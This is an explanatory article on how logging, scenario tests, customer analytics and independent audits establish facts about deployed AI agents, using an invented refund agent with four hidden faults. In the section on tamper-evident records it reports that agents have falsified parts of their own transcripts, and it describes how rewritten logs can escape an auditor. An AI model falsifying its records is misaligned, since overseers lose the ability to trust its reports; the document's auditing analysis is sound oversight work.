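# Logging, testing, customer analytics and independent audit of deployed AI agents: what each can and cannot establish

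## Deployed agents and the questions asked about them

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model takes actions through tools, with little human approval. A tool is any function the model can call in the surrounding software, such as one that looks up an order, sends an email or makes a payment. An agent is deployed once an organisation uses it with real users. Companies use deployed agents to answer customers, prepare insurance approvals and sort software incidents. They also collect evidence about the agents: records of their actions, test results, data on customer outcomes and, less often, findings from outside auditors. A company with extensive evidence of one kind may still be unable to answer a question that requires another kind.

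Definitions of an agent vary in strictness. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent products. It includes only systems that can work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal over several steps, change something in their environment and adapt to new tasks. It excludes agents that serve a single domain, such as a system that only handles refunds. Such a system is still an agent in the ordinary sense, because it can move money without human approval.

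Deployed agents often have less freedom than people assume. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of practitioners responsible for 86 agents in production or pilot use. In 68% of cases, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. About half of the agents mainly served the company's own employees, and 40% served outside customers. Roughly a quarter had between tens of thousands and more than a million users a day. The sample probably overrepresents the researchers' professional networks, and the data date from 2025, so these shares are better read as a pattern than as current rates.

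The builder of an agent is the team or company that makes and configures it, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to work. One firm can be both, but often a business assembles its agent on a supplier's platform, which in turn rents a language model from a third company. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product in which neither side sees all of the other's contribution: the platform supplier cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides duties in a similar way, with developers building the logging into an agent and deployers adapting it to their own setting and protecting the logs. Customers, business buyers and regulators rely on the agent, or on what its owners say about it, but they usually see neither the model nor the logs.

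### An invented refund agent

In this fictional example, a retailer's refund agent handles 100,000 conversations a month. The retailer built the agent itself on a rented language model, so the company is both builder and deployer. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and checks the returns policy. It then either declines the refund or sends a payment instruction through a connector, the software that links it to the payment provider. The agent has four faults that nobody at the company knows about.

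| Fault | What happens | Share of conversations | Conversations a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent promises a 90-day return window; the policy allows 30 days | 1% | 1,000 |
| B | The agent refuses valid refunds to customers writing in a second language | 0.5% | 500 |
| C | The agent reveals another customer's address | 0.02% | 20 |
| D | The customer receives the refund twice because the connector retries; the trace shows one payment | 0.1% | 100 |

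Even if no conversation has more than one fault, more than 98% of conversations have none of the four. A fault's frequency is also a poor guide to its harm, since the rarest of the four exposes somebody's home address.

In Fault D, the connector sends the payment instruction, receives no reply in time and sends it again, and the provider carries out both instructions. The agent called the payment tool only once, and the company's records show only that call. Such a gap is plausible, since *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that current records of agent runs rarely represent retries as identifiable events.

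### Four kinds of evidence

A trace records, in order, the inputs, model calls, tool calls, results and timings of one run. Observability is the practice of recording traces and metrics so that people can reconstruct an agent's behaviour afterwards. The term comes from software operations. OpenTelemetry, the project behind a widely used standard for such data, describes it in its *Observability primer* as a way to ask questions about a system from outside, without knowing its inner workings. Agents need fuller records than ordinary web services because a language model writes much of what passes between the steps and may write it differently next time. *Agent System Operations* (2026) gives the example of a failed refund. An engineer can identify the cause from the log, which shows that one component approved the refund, a warning reported that its output lacked an expected field, and the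 payment interface then rejected the request because that field was missing.

Evaluation means judging behaviour against a stated criterion. Teams can evaluate an agent on live conversations or on scenario tests, which are scripted or simulated tasks with a defined pass condition that the team runs before launch or before a change. In one scenario for the refund agent, a customer might ask to return a jacket bought 45 days ago, and the agent passes if it declines and no money leaves the account. The grader may be a person, a fixed rule or a model judge, which is a language model that grades an agent's outputs. Among the respondents who told Pan and colleagues about their methods, 74% relied on people, 52% on model judges and 42% on rules, and many combined them. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria.

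Customer experience analytics measures how customers fared or felt, using figures such as satisfaction scores and the share of chats closed without a human. Companies used these measures long before they had agents. Many teams rely on this kind of evidence when they lack a formal test set. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no such set and relied instead on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions and the team compares the outcomes. These figures come from real customers, but they may not reveal wrong answers, because a customer who is wrongly told that she has 90 days to return a coat will probably leave a good score.

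An independent audit is an examination against stated criteria by a party that has no stake in the result and has its own access to evidence. It aims to provide assurance, an independent conclusion meant to let others rely on a claim. Its opposite is self-review, in which people judge work that they did or are responsible for. Having its own access to evidence matters as much as having no stake. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit of an agent that rests on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". The wording is harsh, but fault D supports it, because an outside auditor who read only the retailer's traces would count one payment, as the retailer does.

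### Five questions

Someone who wants to know about the refund agent may be asking any of five things:

1. What did the agent do?
2. Was it right, by a stated criterion?
3. How often does it fail across real use?
4. Will that hold under other conditions, or after a change?
5. Can someone with no reason to trust the builder rely on the answer?

A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the next, and the reason is different each time.

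*Agent System Operations* gives the example of an expenses agent that reads a receipt, classifies the expense, checks it against policy and submits the reimbursement. Every step completes without an error, but the payment is wrong because the agent has classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity. The trace records the steps accurately, but that record does not establish that the payment was correct. *Observability, Evaluation, and Production Feedback Loops*, an essay for engineers from The Agent Stack, makes the same point.

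Nian and colleagues show that if a rule depends on a field that the log omits, compliance is undecidable, however many other events the log contains. Suppose the retailer requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above £200, but its traces have no field for approvals. Nobody can then tell from the traces whether a £300 refund broke the rule. Nian and colleagues also ask who or what was responsible for an outcome, which is a separate question when a supplier's platform, a rented model and a retailer's settings all contributed to it.

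Whether an agent got a task right also depends on the criterion, as an experiment in *Agent System Operations* shows. The researchers gave an agent 32 tasks, including order processing, and ran each three times. In 72 of the 96 runs, they deliberately introduced one wrong decision, for instance by having the agent pick the wrong order. Whenever a final check reported a failure, the agent had a chance to repair its work. After repair, 99% of the runs ended in the correct state, but only 50% had avoided an unsafe operation along the way, because the agent could correct the final status but could not undo having altered somebody else's order.

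The choice of criterion also determines whose standard applies. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, distinguishes checking whether a system performs as its owner claims from checking it against criteria that do not depend on those claims. The refund agent could follow the retailer's returns policy exactly, yet the policy could fall short of consumer law.

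Knowing how often a fault occurs in real use requires information about the population, meaning all the real conversations or actions that a claim covers. A verdict on one conversation, or on a hundred test scenarios, does not give that rate. Suppose reviewers at the retailer read 500 conversations picked at random from one month and recognise every fault visible in them. They have a chance of over 99% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of seeing fault A at least once, but only about a 10% chance (1 − 0.9998⁵⁰⁰) of seeing fault C, in which the agent gives out addresses. NIST, the US standards institute, treats monitoring after deployment as crucial partly because AI systems vary in unpredictable ways.

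Claims about every case are harder still to support. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example of a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. One authenticated exception would contradict the claim. To support it, the firm must show that its records captured every such email and that each one met the policy. Consistent records are not enough, because an email that was never logged leaves no noticeable gap.

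Even if the retailer's failure rate for September is accurate, it describes only that month's agent and customers. Suppose that one conversation in twenty comes from a customer writing in a second language. Fault B, which occurs in 0.5% of all conversations, then spoils one in ten of theirs. If the retailer expands abroad and these customers grow to 40% of the traffic, fault B's overall rate rises to 4%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

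Changes to the agent itself are less predictable. Pan and colleagues report that a newer model can break an agent whose instructions and tests were developed around the old one, so some teams keep the old model running alongside its replacement. In *AlphaEval*'s survey, 63% of the companies had low confidence that model updates improved their products. Zhao likewise holds that an evaluation cannot establish whether its results transfer to a new deployment, even when all its records are in order.

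A very good team could answer all of this correctly, measure the faults again after each change and publish the results. But a customer, a business buyer or a regulator would still have only the team's word for it, and the team has an interest in the result. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that companies use internal audits to improve their systems, but that outsiders do not regard these audits as credible and independent. Outsiders also have little else to go on. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of their 30 agents, and no information about such testing for 23. But independence does not make up for weak evidence. An auditor with no stake in the retailer who read the same 500 conversations would most likely miss fault C too.

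### How the terms run together

Part of the confusion comes from the products. Companies that began by selling tools for traces and metrics have added ways to grade outputs, and *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) found that most observability tools for agents now bundle traces with test datasets, experiments and evaluations. This makes it convenient for engineers to turn a bad conversation into a test case in the same tool. But an error rate and a model judge's quality score may also appear together on a dashboard labelled "observability", even though the error rate counts events and the score is a model's assessment of them. The Agent Stack describes teams that believe installing tracing gives them evaluation, and others that believe adding a model judge gives them observability.

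The meaning of "audit" has drifted further. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) notes that people use the word for many different kinds of evaluation. The Singapore Consensus ties "auditability" to logging and audit trails. In The Agent Stack, an audit trail is a record of who authorised an action, under which policy and with what effect. An auditor might want to read such a record, but it can exist without any audit taking place. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that cover the system around the model as well as the model itself. They counted more than 28 different approaches, including scorecards, catalogues and software plug-ins, and nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed a method without applying an existing one.

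Papers on AI auditing define "audit" and "auditor" differently. *AI auditing* (2024) allows a company's own employees to conduct an audit if they are adequately separate from the engineers who built the system. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sorts auditors by who engages them: internal auditors come from within the organisation, external auditors work for it under contract, and third-party auditors are not hired by it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reserves "audit" for a check on outcomes, mostly after deployment, and uses "assurance" for a broader and more constructive review that also covers how the system was built. A retailer that advertised its refund agent as "audited" might mean that an employee had filled in a checklist, that the software kept a log of approvals, or that an outside firm had examined the agent.

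## Logging and tracing what an agent does

Engineers have to add code to record each step an agent takes, which they call instrumenting the agent. Their choices limit what anyone can find out later, because the people who grade the agent's conversations and the auditors who examine them often work from the same traces.

### How engineers record a run

Many libraries for building agents include instrumentation for calls to the language model. Tool calls are easier to miss because a company's own code often runs the tools. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* encourages developers to manually instrument any tool calls that automatic instrumentation does not cover. If they overlook a tool, the trace has no entry for what the tool did and no indication that an entry is missing.

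A trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation with a name, a start time, a duration and a set of labelled fields. Spans can contain other spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span called `invoke_agent` for a whole run. Inside it, each model call has a `chat` span and each tool call has an `execute_tool` span. Every span must include the operation's name and, if the operation ended in an error, the type of error.

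OpenTelemetry also recommends recording how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each call used, which model the agent requested and which model answered. The name of the answering model may reveal that a supplier has put a newer version behind an old name. The provider's name is less dependable because the instrumentation may not detect that an intermediary is passing the requests to another company's model.

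Each customer message usually produces its own trace, and a conversation identifier links the traces from one conversation. Honeycomb, which sells observability software, requires the identifier on every span in a conversation, whereas OpenTelemetry specifies it only when it is available. Without it, an engineer may find the message in which the agent refused a refund but not the earlier one in which the customer explained the problem.

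The standard is still changing. The project moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, notes that the repository still had no official release on 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in each of the five versions from 1.37 to 1.41. One version renamed the field for the model's provider. Another split `invoke_agent` into one span for agents that run inside the company's own program and one for agents that run elsewhere as a service. Older instrumentation keeps writing the old format unless somebody changes the setting. Two products can therefore follow the standard but use different names for the same thing, and a dashboard that searches for the new name will miss runs recorded under the old one.

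By default, a trace leaves out what the customer and the agent said. OpenTelemetry treats instructions, customers' messages and model outputs as sensitive and often large, so instrumentation should capture them only if the user opts in. The details passed to a tool and the results it returns are optional too. With the default settings, the retailer could see that the model wrote 54 tokens and that the payment tool ran, but not what the agent told the customer or how much it paid.

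A company that wants the content can either copy the text onto the spans or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry considers copying best suited to settings such as pre-production testing. It recommends separate storage in production if the volume is large or the data is sensitive, because the company can then let engineers see timings but not customers' messages. The project has not yet documented a common way to write those references.

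Companies can also redact the text before storing it. Replacing every postal address with a placeholder protects customers, but it makes it harder to find fault C, in which the refund agent reveals another customer's address. A reviewer could see that a reply contained an address but not whose it was.

Storing every trace costs money, so a company may keep only a sample. If the software decides at the start of a run whether to keep the trace, it can use only the information available then. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available for this decision, such as the operation, the provider and the requested model, but none of them shows how the run will end. Suppose the retailer keeps one run in ten at random. Fault C affects 20 conversations a month, so the retailer keeps traces of two of them on average, and there is about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that it keeps none.

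The retailer could instead wait until each run ends, keep every run that produced an error and sample the rest. This would preserve the crashes but would not help capture the refund agent's four faults, because none of them produces an error. Storing the content separately helps more. If a company has set up a step to upload the content, OpenTelemetry recommends running that step whether or not the trace is kept.

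The company also has to decide how long to keep its traces. Deleting them early saves money and limits how much personal data the company holds, but disputes can arise late. A customer who relies on the 90-day promise in fault A may bring her coat back on day 60, and if the retailer deletes traces after a month, neither side can show what the agent told her. In some cases the law sets a minimum period for keeping logs.

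Dashboards summarize what the spans contain, such as the number of runs per hour, the share that ended in an error and how long they took. An alert notifies an engineer when one of these figures crosses a threshold. LangChain's *Evaluating AI Agents at the Run, Trace, and Thread Level* (2026) recommends alerts for sudden rises in errors, delays and bad scores from automatic grading. If the payment provider went offline, the refund agent's error rate would jump and an engineer would be alerted within minutes. The four faults produce no such jump. Fault B, for example, adds 500 wrongful refusals to 100,000 conversations every month, and if it has done so since launch, it has never caused a visible change in the dashboard's figures.

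### One refund, line by line

In the following invented trace, a customer asks the refund agent to take back a jacket that cost £64 and arrived 12 days ago. The retailer records the inputs and outputs of its tools, but not the text of messages. Times are in seconds from the start of the run.

| Line | Span | Inside line | Start | Duration | Recorded details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `invoke_agent` refund_agent | – | 0.0 | 11.5 | Agent version 3.2; conversation 4471 |
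| 2 | `chat` | 1 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1,850 tokens in, 31 out; stopped to call a tool |
| 3 | `execute_tool` look_up_order | 1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | Order 88213; jacket, £64, delivered 12 days ago |
| 4 | Database query | 3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | One row returned |
| 5 | `chat` | 1 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1,960 tokens in, 28 out; stopped to call a tool |
| 6 | `execute_tool` check_policy | 1 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 30-day window; refund allowed |
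| 7 | `chat` | 1 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2,020 tokens in, 35 out; stopped to call a tool |
| 8 | `execute_tool` send_refund | 1 | 4.1 | 5.9 | Order 88213, £64; result "accepted" |
| 9 | `chat` | 1 | 10.0 | 1.4 | 2,090 tokens in, 54 out; finished |

Line 1 covers the whole run. It gives the agent's version and has no error field, so the software finished normally. In line 2 the model reads its instructions and the customer's message, then produces a request for the order lookup. Line 3 is that lookup. Line 4, nested inside line 3, is the database query that answered it. The trace includes this query because the retailer has also instrumented its order database.

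In line 5 the model requests a policy check, and line 6 records the answer that the jacket is within the 30-day window. Line 7 is the model call that leads to the payment. In line 8 the agent's software calls the payment tool to pay £64 and gets the reply "accepted" 5.9 seconds later. The model then writes its final message to the customer in line 9. The trace records the length of that message but not its text.

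The customer received £128, although this looks like a correct refund. The connector had no reply after five seconds, so it sent the payment instruction again (fault D). Line 8 has no span inside it, unlike the order lookup in line 3, because nobody has instrumented the connector. The trace's only sign of the repeat instruction is the 5.9-second duration, which a slow payment provider would also produce.

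### What the retailer can learn from its traces

If the logging worked and nobody has changed the record, a trace establishes that the recorded steps happened and in what order. The retailer can show that its agent checked the policy before it sent the money, which the final message alone would not show. A team that looks only at answers would also miss the faulty steps LangChain describes, where an agent calls the wrong tool or repeats a search needlessly but still reaches the right answer, then fails the next time it takes the same route.

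Traces are most useful once somebody knows that a run went wrong. Suppose the customer with the coat does complain in time, and the retailer has kept the messages. An engineer finds the conversation by its identifier and looks for the policy check. If the check returned 30 days and the agent wrote 90, the model made the mistake. If the check returned 90, the tool is reading an outdated policy. If there was no check, the agent answered without looking up the policy. Each of these problems needs a different repair, and without the trace the engineer would have to guess which one occurred.

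Without a complaint, the engineer has no reason to open that trace rather than any other. LangChain estimates that a person can review 50 to 100 traces an hour, so reading all the refund agent's conversations would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours a month.

Faults A, B and C all appear as normal, successful runs. An error field records events such as timeouts and rejected certificates, not wrong statements to customers. When the agent refuses a valid refund to somebody writing in a second language, the trace looks like that of a correct refusal. When it reveals another customer's address, the trace shows a successful lookup. A careful reader might notice that the order number in the lookup belongs to somebody else, but only by comparing it with the account of the customer in the conversation.

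A trace also can't establish why the model acted as it did. Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can record that text where the supplier makes it available. But the text is also model output, and it may not accurately describe what led to the action. If the model writes that it is refusing a refund because the receipt is missing, the trace shows only that the model wrote this. To find out whether the customer's language affected the decision, an engineer would have to run the same request in fluent English, changing nothing else, enough times to rule out chance.

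### Who could have altered the record

The retailer keeps its traces on its own servers, where an employee with the right access could edit them. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have altered it without detection.

| Grade | Kind of evidence | Who could still falsify it undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account of what it did | The agent, and anyone who controls the system |
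| 1 | Logs that the provider or operator controls | The operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | Signed records, with fingerprints held by an outside witness | A provider that writes a false record in the first place |
| 3 | Records made inside attested hardware | An attacker who breaks the security of the hardware |

A monthly report in which the refund agent states that it followed the policy would be grade 0. The retailer's traces are grade 1, assuming the agent cannot reach the logs. That assumption can fail, since agents have falsified parts of their own transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. A refund agent with a few fixed tools has much less opportunity to do this than an agent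 that can run any command on a computer.

Moving from grade 1 to grade 2 takes some cryptography, and the simplest version is a hash chain. It works like this:

1. When the software writes a record, it also computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the record's contents. Changing a single character gives a different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way of making a second record with the same one.
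2. The software computes each new fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint together. In symbols, hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ), where rₙ is the new record and H is the hash function. The latest fingerprint therefore depends on every record before it.
3. At regular times the retailer sends the latest fingerprint to a witness, an outside organisation that stores it with the date.
4. An auditor later recomputes the chain from the retailer's records and compares the result with the witness's copy.

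Suppose an employee changes the £64 in line 8 of the trace to £46. The fingerprint of that record changes, and so does every fingerprint after it. If the retailer held the only copy of the chain, the employee could recompute those fingerprints and everything would match again. But the recomputed fingerprints wouldn't match the witness's copy. That copy protects only the records made before it was sent, so a retailer that sends one fingerprint each night can still rewrite the day's records until then.

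Ghanem and Al-Bander use a more efficient arrangement called a Merkle tree, in which the software hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. An auditor needs at most 17 other fingerprints to confirm that a log of 100,000 records contains a particular record. A further check confirms that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, so the operator can't drop a record or show different histories to different people. The software also signs each record with a secret key, which lets the auditor check where the record came from.

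None of this helps if the record was false when the retailer wrote it, because the chain would preserve the false version. Attested hardware addresses this problem by running the agent in a sealed part of the processor, which measures the code and settings loaded there and signs the result. The system ties the key that signs the records to this signed measurement. An auditor can compare the measurement with a published one and conclude that only the expected code produced the records.

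Attestation establishes which program ran, but not whether it ran correctly. An agent whose expected code is faulty will still wrongly promise customers 90 days inside sealed hardware. Attesting the refund agent is also difficult in practice because its language model is rented and runs on a supplier's machines. The retailer could attest its own part of the system, but the supplier would have to attest the rest. The supplier could instead prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output, but Ghanem and Al-Bander consider this technique unready for production use with the largest models.

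In this scheme, the evidence for a conclusion gets the grade of the weakest record that the conclusion depends on. If an auditor of the refund agent relied on signed traces and an ordinary spreadsheet of approvals, the evidence would be grade 1. The rule is strict because somebody who wants to hide a payment needs to alter only one of the records.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an invented agent that checks invoices and flags suspicious ones. In one of their four test cases, the operator rewrites the agent's log afterwards. If the evidence is grade 1, an auditor appointed by a regulator and using entirely different software never detects the rewriting in their model. They assume that rewriting leaves nothing to find below grade 2, so this result illustrates their argument and doesn't measure real audits. None of the four cases requires grade 3, which a company needs only if it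 has to rule out records that were false from the start.

Stronger evidence also reduces privacy, since it means keeping more records for longer. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest making records tamper-evident only if a conclusion will rest on them. The retailer might protect its payment records this way and leave out small talk. It could also put only fingerprints in the chain and store the messages separately. Deleting a message would then leave the chain intact, although nobody could check that message any more.

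### Intact records of only part of what happened

Signing the trace of the £64 refund would not reveal the second payment. Every signature would be valid and the fingerprints would match, because nobody has altered anything. The grades cover whether somebody could have changed a record (its integrity), not how much of what happened the record includes (its coverage).

Ghanem and Al-Bander take two examples from Certisyn, a company that provides verification infrastructure. Certisyn keeps a register of 3,413 public web addresses, which it had read a total of 4,734 times. Its software stopped reading at 8,388,608 bytes (8 MiB). The readings for 74 addresses were exactly this long, so the software may have cut those pages off. Certisyn excluded these addresses, along with eight more whose pages exceeded the limit once decompressed. The fingerprint of a cut-off page is correct, and the company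 could have it signed, witnessed and attested, but it is evidence about only the first part of the page.

In the other example, Certisyn found 298 pages whose fingerprint had changed between readings, and 294 of them still had exactly the same number of bytes. A check that compared only length would have missed nearly all of these changes. It would also miss the employee's change from £64 to £46, which leaves the trace the same length.

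One company took these measurements on its own register of web pages, so they don't show how often agents' traces are incomplete. But traces can be cut off in a similar way. OpenTelemetry warns that a conversation may be too large for the system that stores it, and it allows instrumentation to shorten individual messages. The trace of a long conversation could therefore be missing a promise the agent made.

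Ghanem and Al-Bander propose attaching a declared scope to every record that a conclusion depends on. The scope states whether the recording finished, which population the record comes from, and what it leaves out and why. They keep the scope separate from the grades because a record's completeness doesn't determine how well it is protected against falsification. An auditor may use a record without a declared scope only for what it directly shows.

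For September, the retailer might declare that all its traces finished recording and that they come from all 100,000 conversations on its website. It would add that the traces omit the text of messages, for privacy, and the connector's exchanges with the payment provider, because nobody has instrumented the connector. A reader would know from the second omission that the traces can't rule out double payments, even though the retailer doesn't know that any have occurred.

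However, the retailer writes this declaration itself and can list only the omissions it knows about. A witnessed chain reveals whether a record has been removed from it, but not whether the software failed to log a conversation in the first place. Checking the figure of 100,000 would require a count from another system, such as the web server that opened the chats.

### How common logging is

Logging appears to be much more common than evaluation. In a survey by LangChain, which sells software for both, 89% of organisations had observability in place, 52% ran evaluations on test sets, and 37% evaluated live traffic. At least 37% of the organisations (89 minus 52) therefore had observability but ran no evaluations on test sets.

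A vendor's survey probably reaches more companies that already use such tools than a random sample would, so 89% may be too high for companies in general. "Observability" could also mean anything from a count of errors to a full record of every message. The finding that observability is more common than testing is more credible than the exact percentages. It is consistent with the interviews by Pan and colleagues, in which most teams had no formal test set. Tracing also takes less work to set up, because a library can begin recording an agent's model calls with little new code, whereas a test set requires somebody to decide, case by case, what the agent should have done.

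## Testing an agent on scenarios before launch

A test suite is a collection of scenarios, and most of the work in building one is deciding what the agent should do in each. The team also has to provide a simulated customer for the agent to talk to and a safe copy of the agent's tools. The team can then find failures before they reach real customers.

### Building and running a suite

A team may test its agent to estimate how often it fails or to find out how it handles a particular danger. To estimate the failure rate, the team needs scenarios that resemble real traffic, including the many routine requests that the agent handles well. To test a danger, the team writes scenarios about it, even if it is rare. The team should report the two sets of results separately, because the failure rate on a suite full of attempted fraud is a poor estimate of how often the agent fails with ordinary customers.

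Suppose the retailer writes this scenario for its refund agent:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Starting data | One customer with two orders: a £40 scarf delivered 12 days ago and a £90 coat delivered 45 days ago |
| Instructions for the simulated customer | Ask to return both items. Give the delivery dates only if the agent asks. Object once to a refusal, then accept it |
| Required final state | One refund of £40 and no other change to the database |
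| Required statement | The return window is 30 days |
| Forbidden actions | Paying before the customer confirms; giving out anybody else's address |

The simulated customer is usually a second language model, which reads the agent's messages but can't see its tool calls. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its tools. It looks up orders in a database of invented customers and sends refund requests to a stand-in payment provider, which records them without moving money. After each run, software restores the database so that one run's refunds can't affect the next.

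The software then checks the pass condition. It compares the final database with the expected one, so the agent can word its messages as it likes and look things up in any order. Required statements need a separate check, since the database doesn't show what the agent told the customer. The software searches the trace for forbidden actions, because a refund paid too early leaves the same final state as one paid after the customer agreed. Teams often use a model to judge vaguer criteria, such as whether a refusal was clear.

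Both language models may word their messages differently each time, so the agent can pass a scenario once and fail it on the next attempt. The team therefore runs each scenario several times.

### τ-bench and its successors

*τ-bench* (2024) is a widely used public suite of this kind, written by Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents. Its retail part has 115 tasks, 15 tools and 1,000 invented orders. Its airline part has 50 tasks and more complicated rules about baggage, payment and cancellations.

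In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent scores 1 if the return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain "54.04" and "41.64", and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 doesn't guarantee correct conduct, because the agent might have issued the return without asking the customer to confirm it.

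This method works only if each task has one correct outcome. If the instructions don't name a payment method, the simulated customer may choose a different one each time, and a correct agent will sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and examined those with low success rates. Scoring is quick and repeatable as a result, but the suite leaves out customers who haven't decided what they want.

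Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task, averaged across tasks. If the attempts are independent and the agent passes each with probability p, its chance of passing all k attempts at a task is pᵏ. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the same agent, pass@8 is almost 100%. Pass@k is suitable when someone can generate several versions of a program and keep one that works, but a refund agent has to get each customer's case right the first time.

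To estimate pass^k, the chance that an agent passes all k attempts at a task, a team runs each task n times, counts the successes c and computes C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If an agent passes 9 of 10 attempts, nine of the 45 ways to choose eight attempts avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 for that task is 20%. An agent with a true success rate of 90% has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or 43%. The 20% estimate is lower because ten attempts are too few to determine the true rate. Such an agent will pass all ten attempts on some tasks, giving an estimate of 100%, and its estimates will average 43% over many tasks.

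Two agents with the same 90% average success rate can have different scores on pass^8, the average chance of passing a task on all eight attempts. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each task scores 43%, while one that always passes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth scores 90%, and its fault is easier to locate. Published scores suggest that real agents are closer to the second pattern. In 2024, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks on one attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%.

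A consistent agent can still perform badly, because failing the same tasks every time also counts as consistency. On *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, part of Princeton's HAL leaderboard for agents, one agent with 72.3% accuracy scores 0.58 for consistent outcomes, while another with 32.1% accuracy scores 0.69.

The original tasks have become much easier for new models. GPT-4o passed only 35% of the airline tasks in 2024, whereas Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that the best models of 2026 routinely score above 80% on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The telecom tasks come from *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025), in which the customer also has tools and the agent has to guide her in using them. Success rates were markedly lower when agents had to guide a customer than when they worked alone.

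*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a harder successor, tests agents on banking tasks whose rules they must find in about 700 linked documents. According to Sierra, a task requires an average of 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents. When Sierra released the suite in March 2026, the best model passed 25.5% of tasks on one attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts (pass^4). GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* with 51.3%. Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, so part of the difference from Sierra's figures may come from the set-up.

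These scores compare language models on invented companies' policies. The retailer has its own policy, tools and customers, so none of the scores gives its refund agent's failure rate. The retailer can copy the method, but it has to write its own scenarios.

### How much a perfect score establishes

Suppose the retailer draws 500 scenarios at random from its real traffic and the agent passes them all. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

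(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. With 500 passes the bound is 0.6%, so as many as 600 of the refund agent's 100,000 monthly conversations could still fail. If the agent had failed one scenario, the bound would be about 0.95%.

Each of the n scenarios must be a separate draw from real traffic. Running 50 scenarios ten times each produces 500 results but covers only 50 situations, so the bound is 3/50, or 6%. The formula also doesn't apply if the team keeps repairing the agent until it passes the same 500 scenarios. The team has then fitted the agent to those scenarios and needs new ones to estimate the failure rate.

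The formula also assumes that the pass condition detects every failure. For each of the refund agent's faults, the next table gives the chance that 500 scenarios sampled to match real traffic would include it at least once, and a reason the suite could still miss it.

| Fault | Chance that it occurs at least once | How the suite could still miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A: promises 90 days | 99% | The expected answer comes from the same wrong policy text |
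| B: refuses valid refunds to second-language customers | 92% | The simulated customers all write fluent English |
| C: reveals another customer's address | 9.5% | The pass condition doesn't search for other people's addresses |
| D: pays twice | 39% | The sandbox replaces the connector that sends the second instruction |

Fault A is common enough to appear in almost any suite of this size. But if the agent reads an outdated policy page that allows 90 days, and the employee who writes the tests copies the expected answers from that page, the agent passes because the test contains the same mistake. Catching the fault would require expected answers from another source, such as the terms the retailer's lawyers approved.

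The 92% for fault B assumes that one scenario in twenty has a second-language customer, as in the retailer's traffic. If employees write all the scenarios in fluent English, the chance falls to zero, however many they write. A suite drawn only from conversations with second-language customers needs far fewer scenarios. Fault B affects one in ten of these conversations, so 30 scenarios have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of showing it.

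Fault C is too rare for this kind of sampling. The retailer would need about 15,000 passes to bring the upper bound down to 0.02%, the fault's actual rate. Even if the fault appeared in a run, a pass condition like τ-bench's could miss it, because that condition checks whether the agent's messages contain the required text, not what else they reveal.

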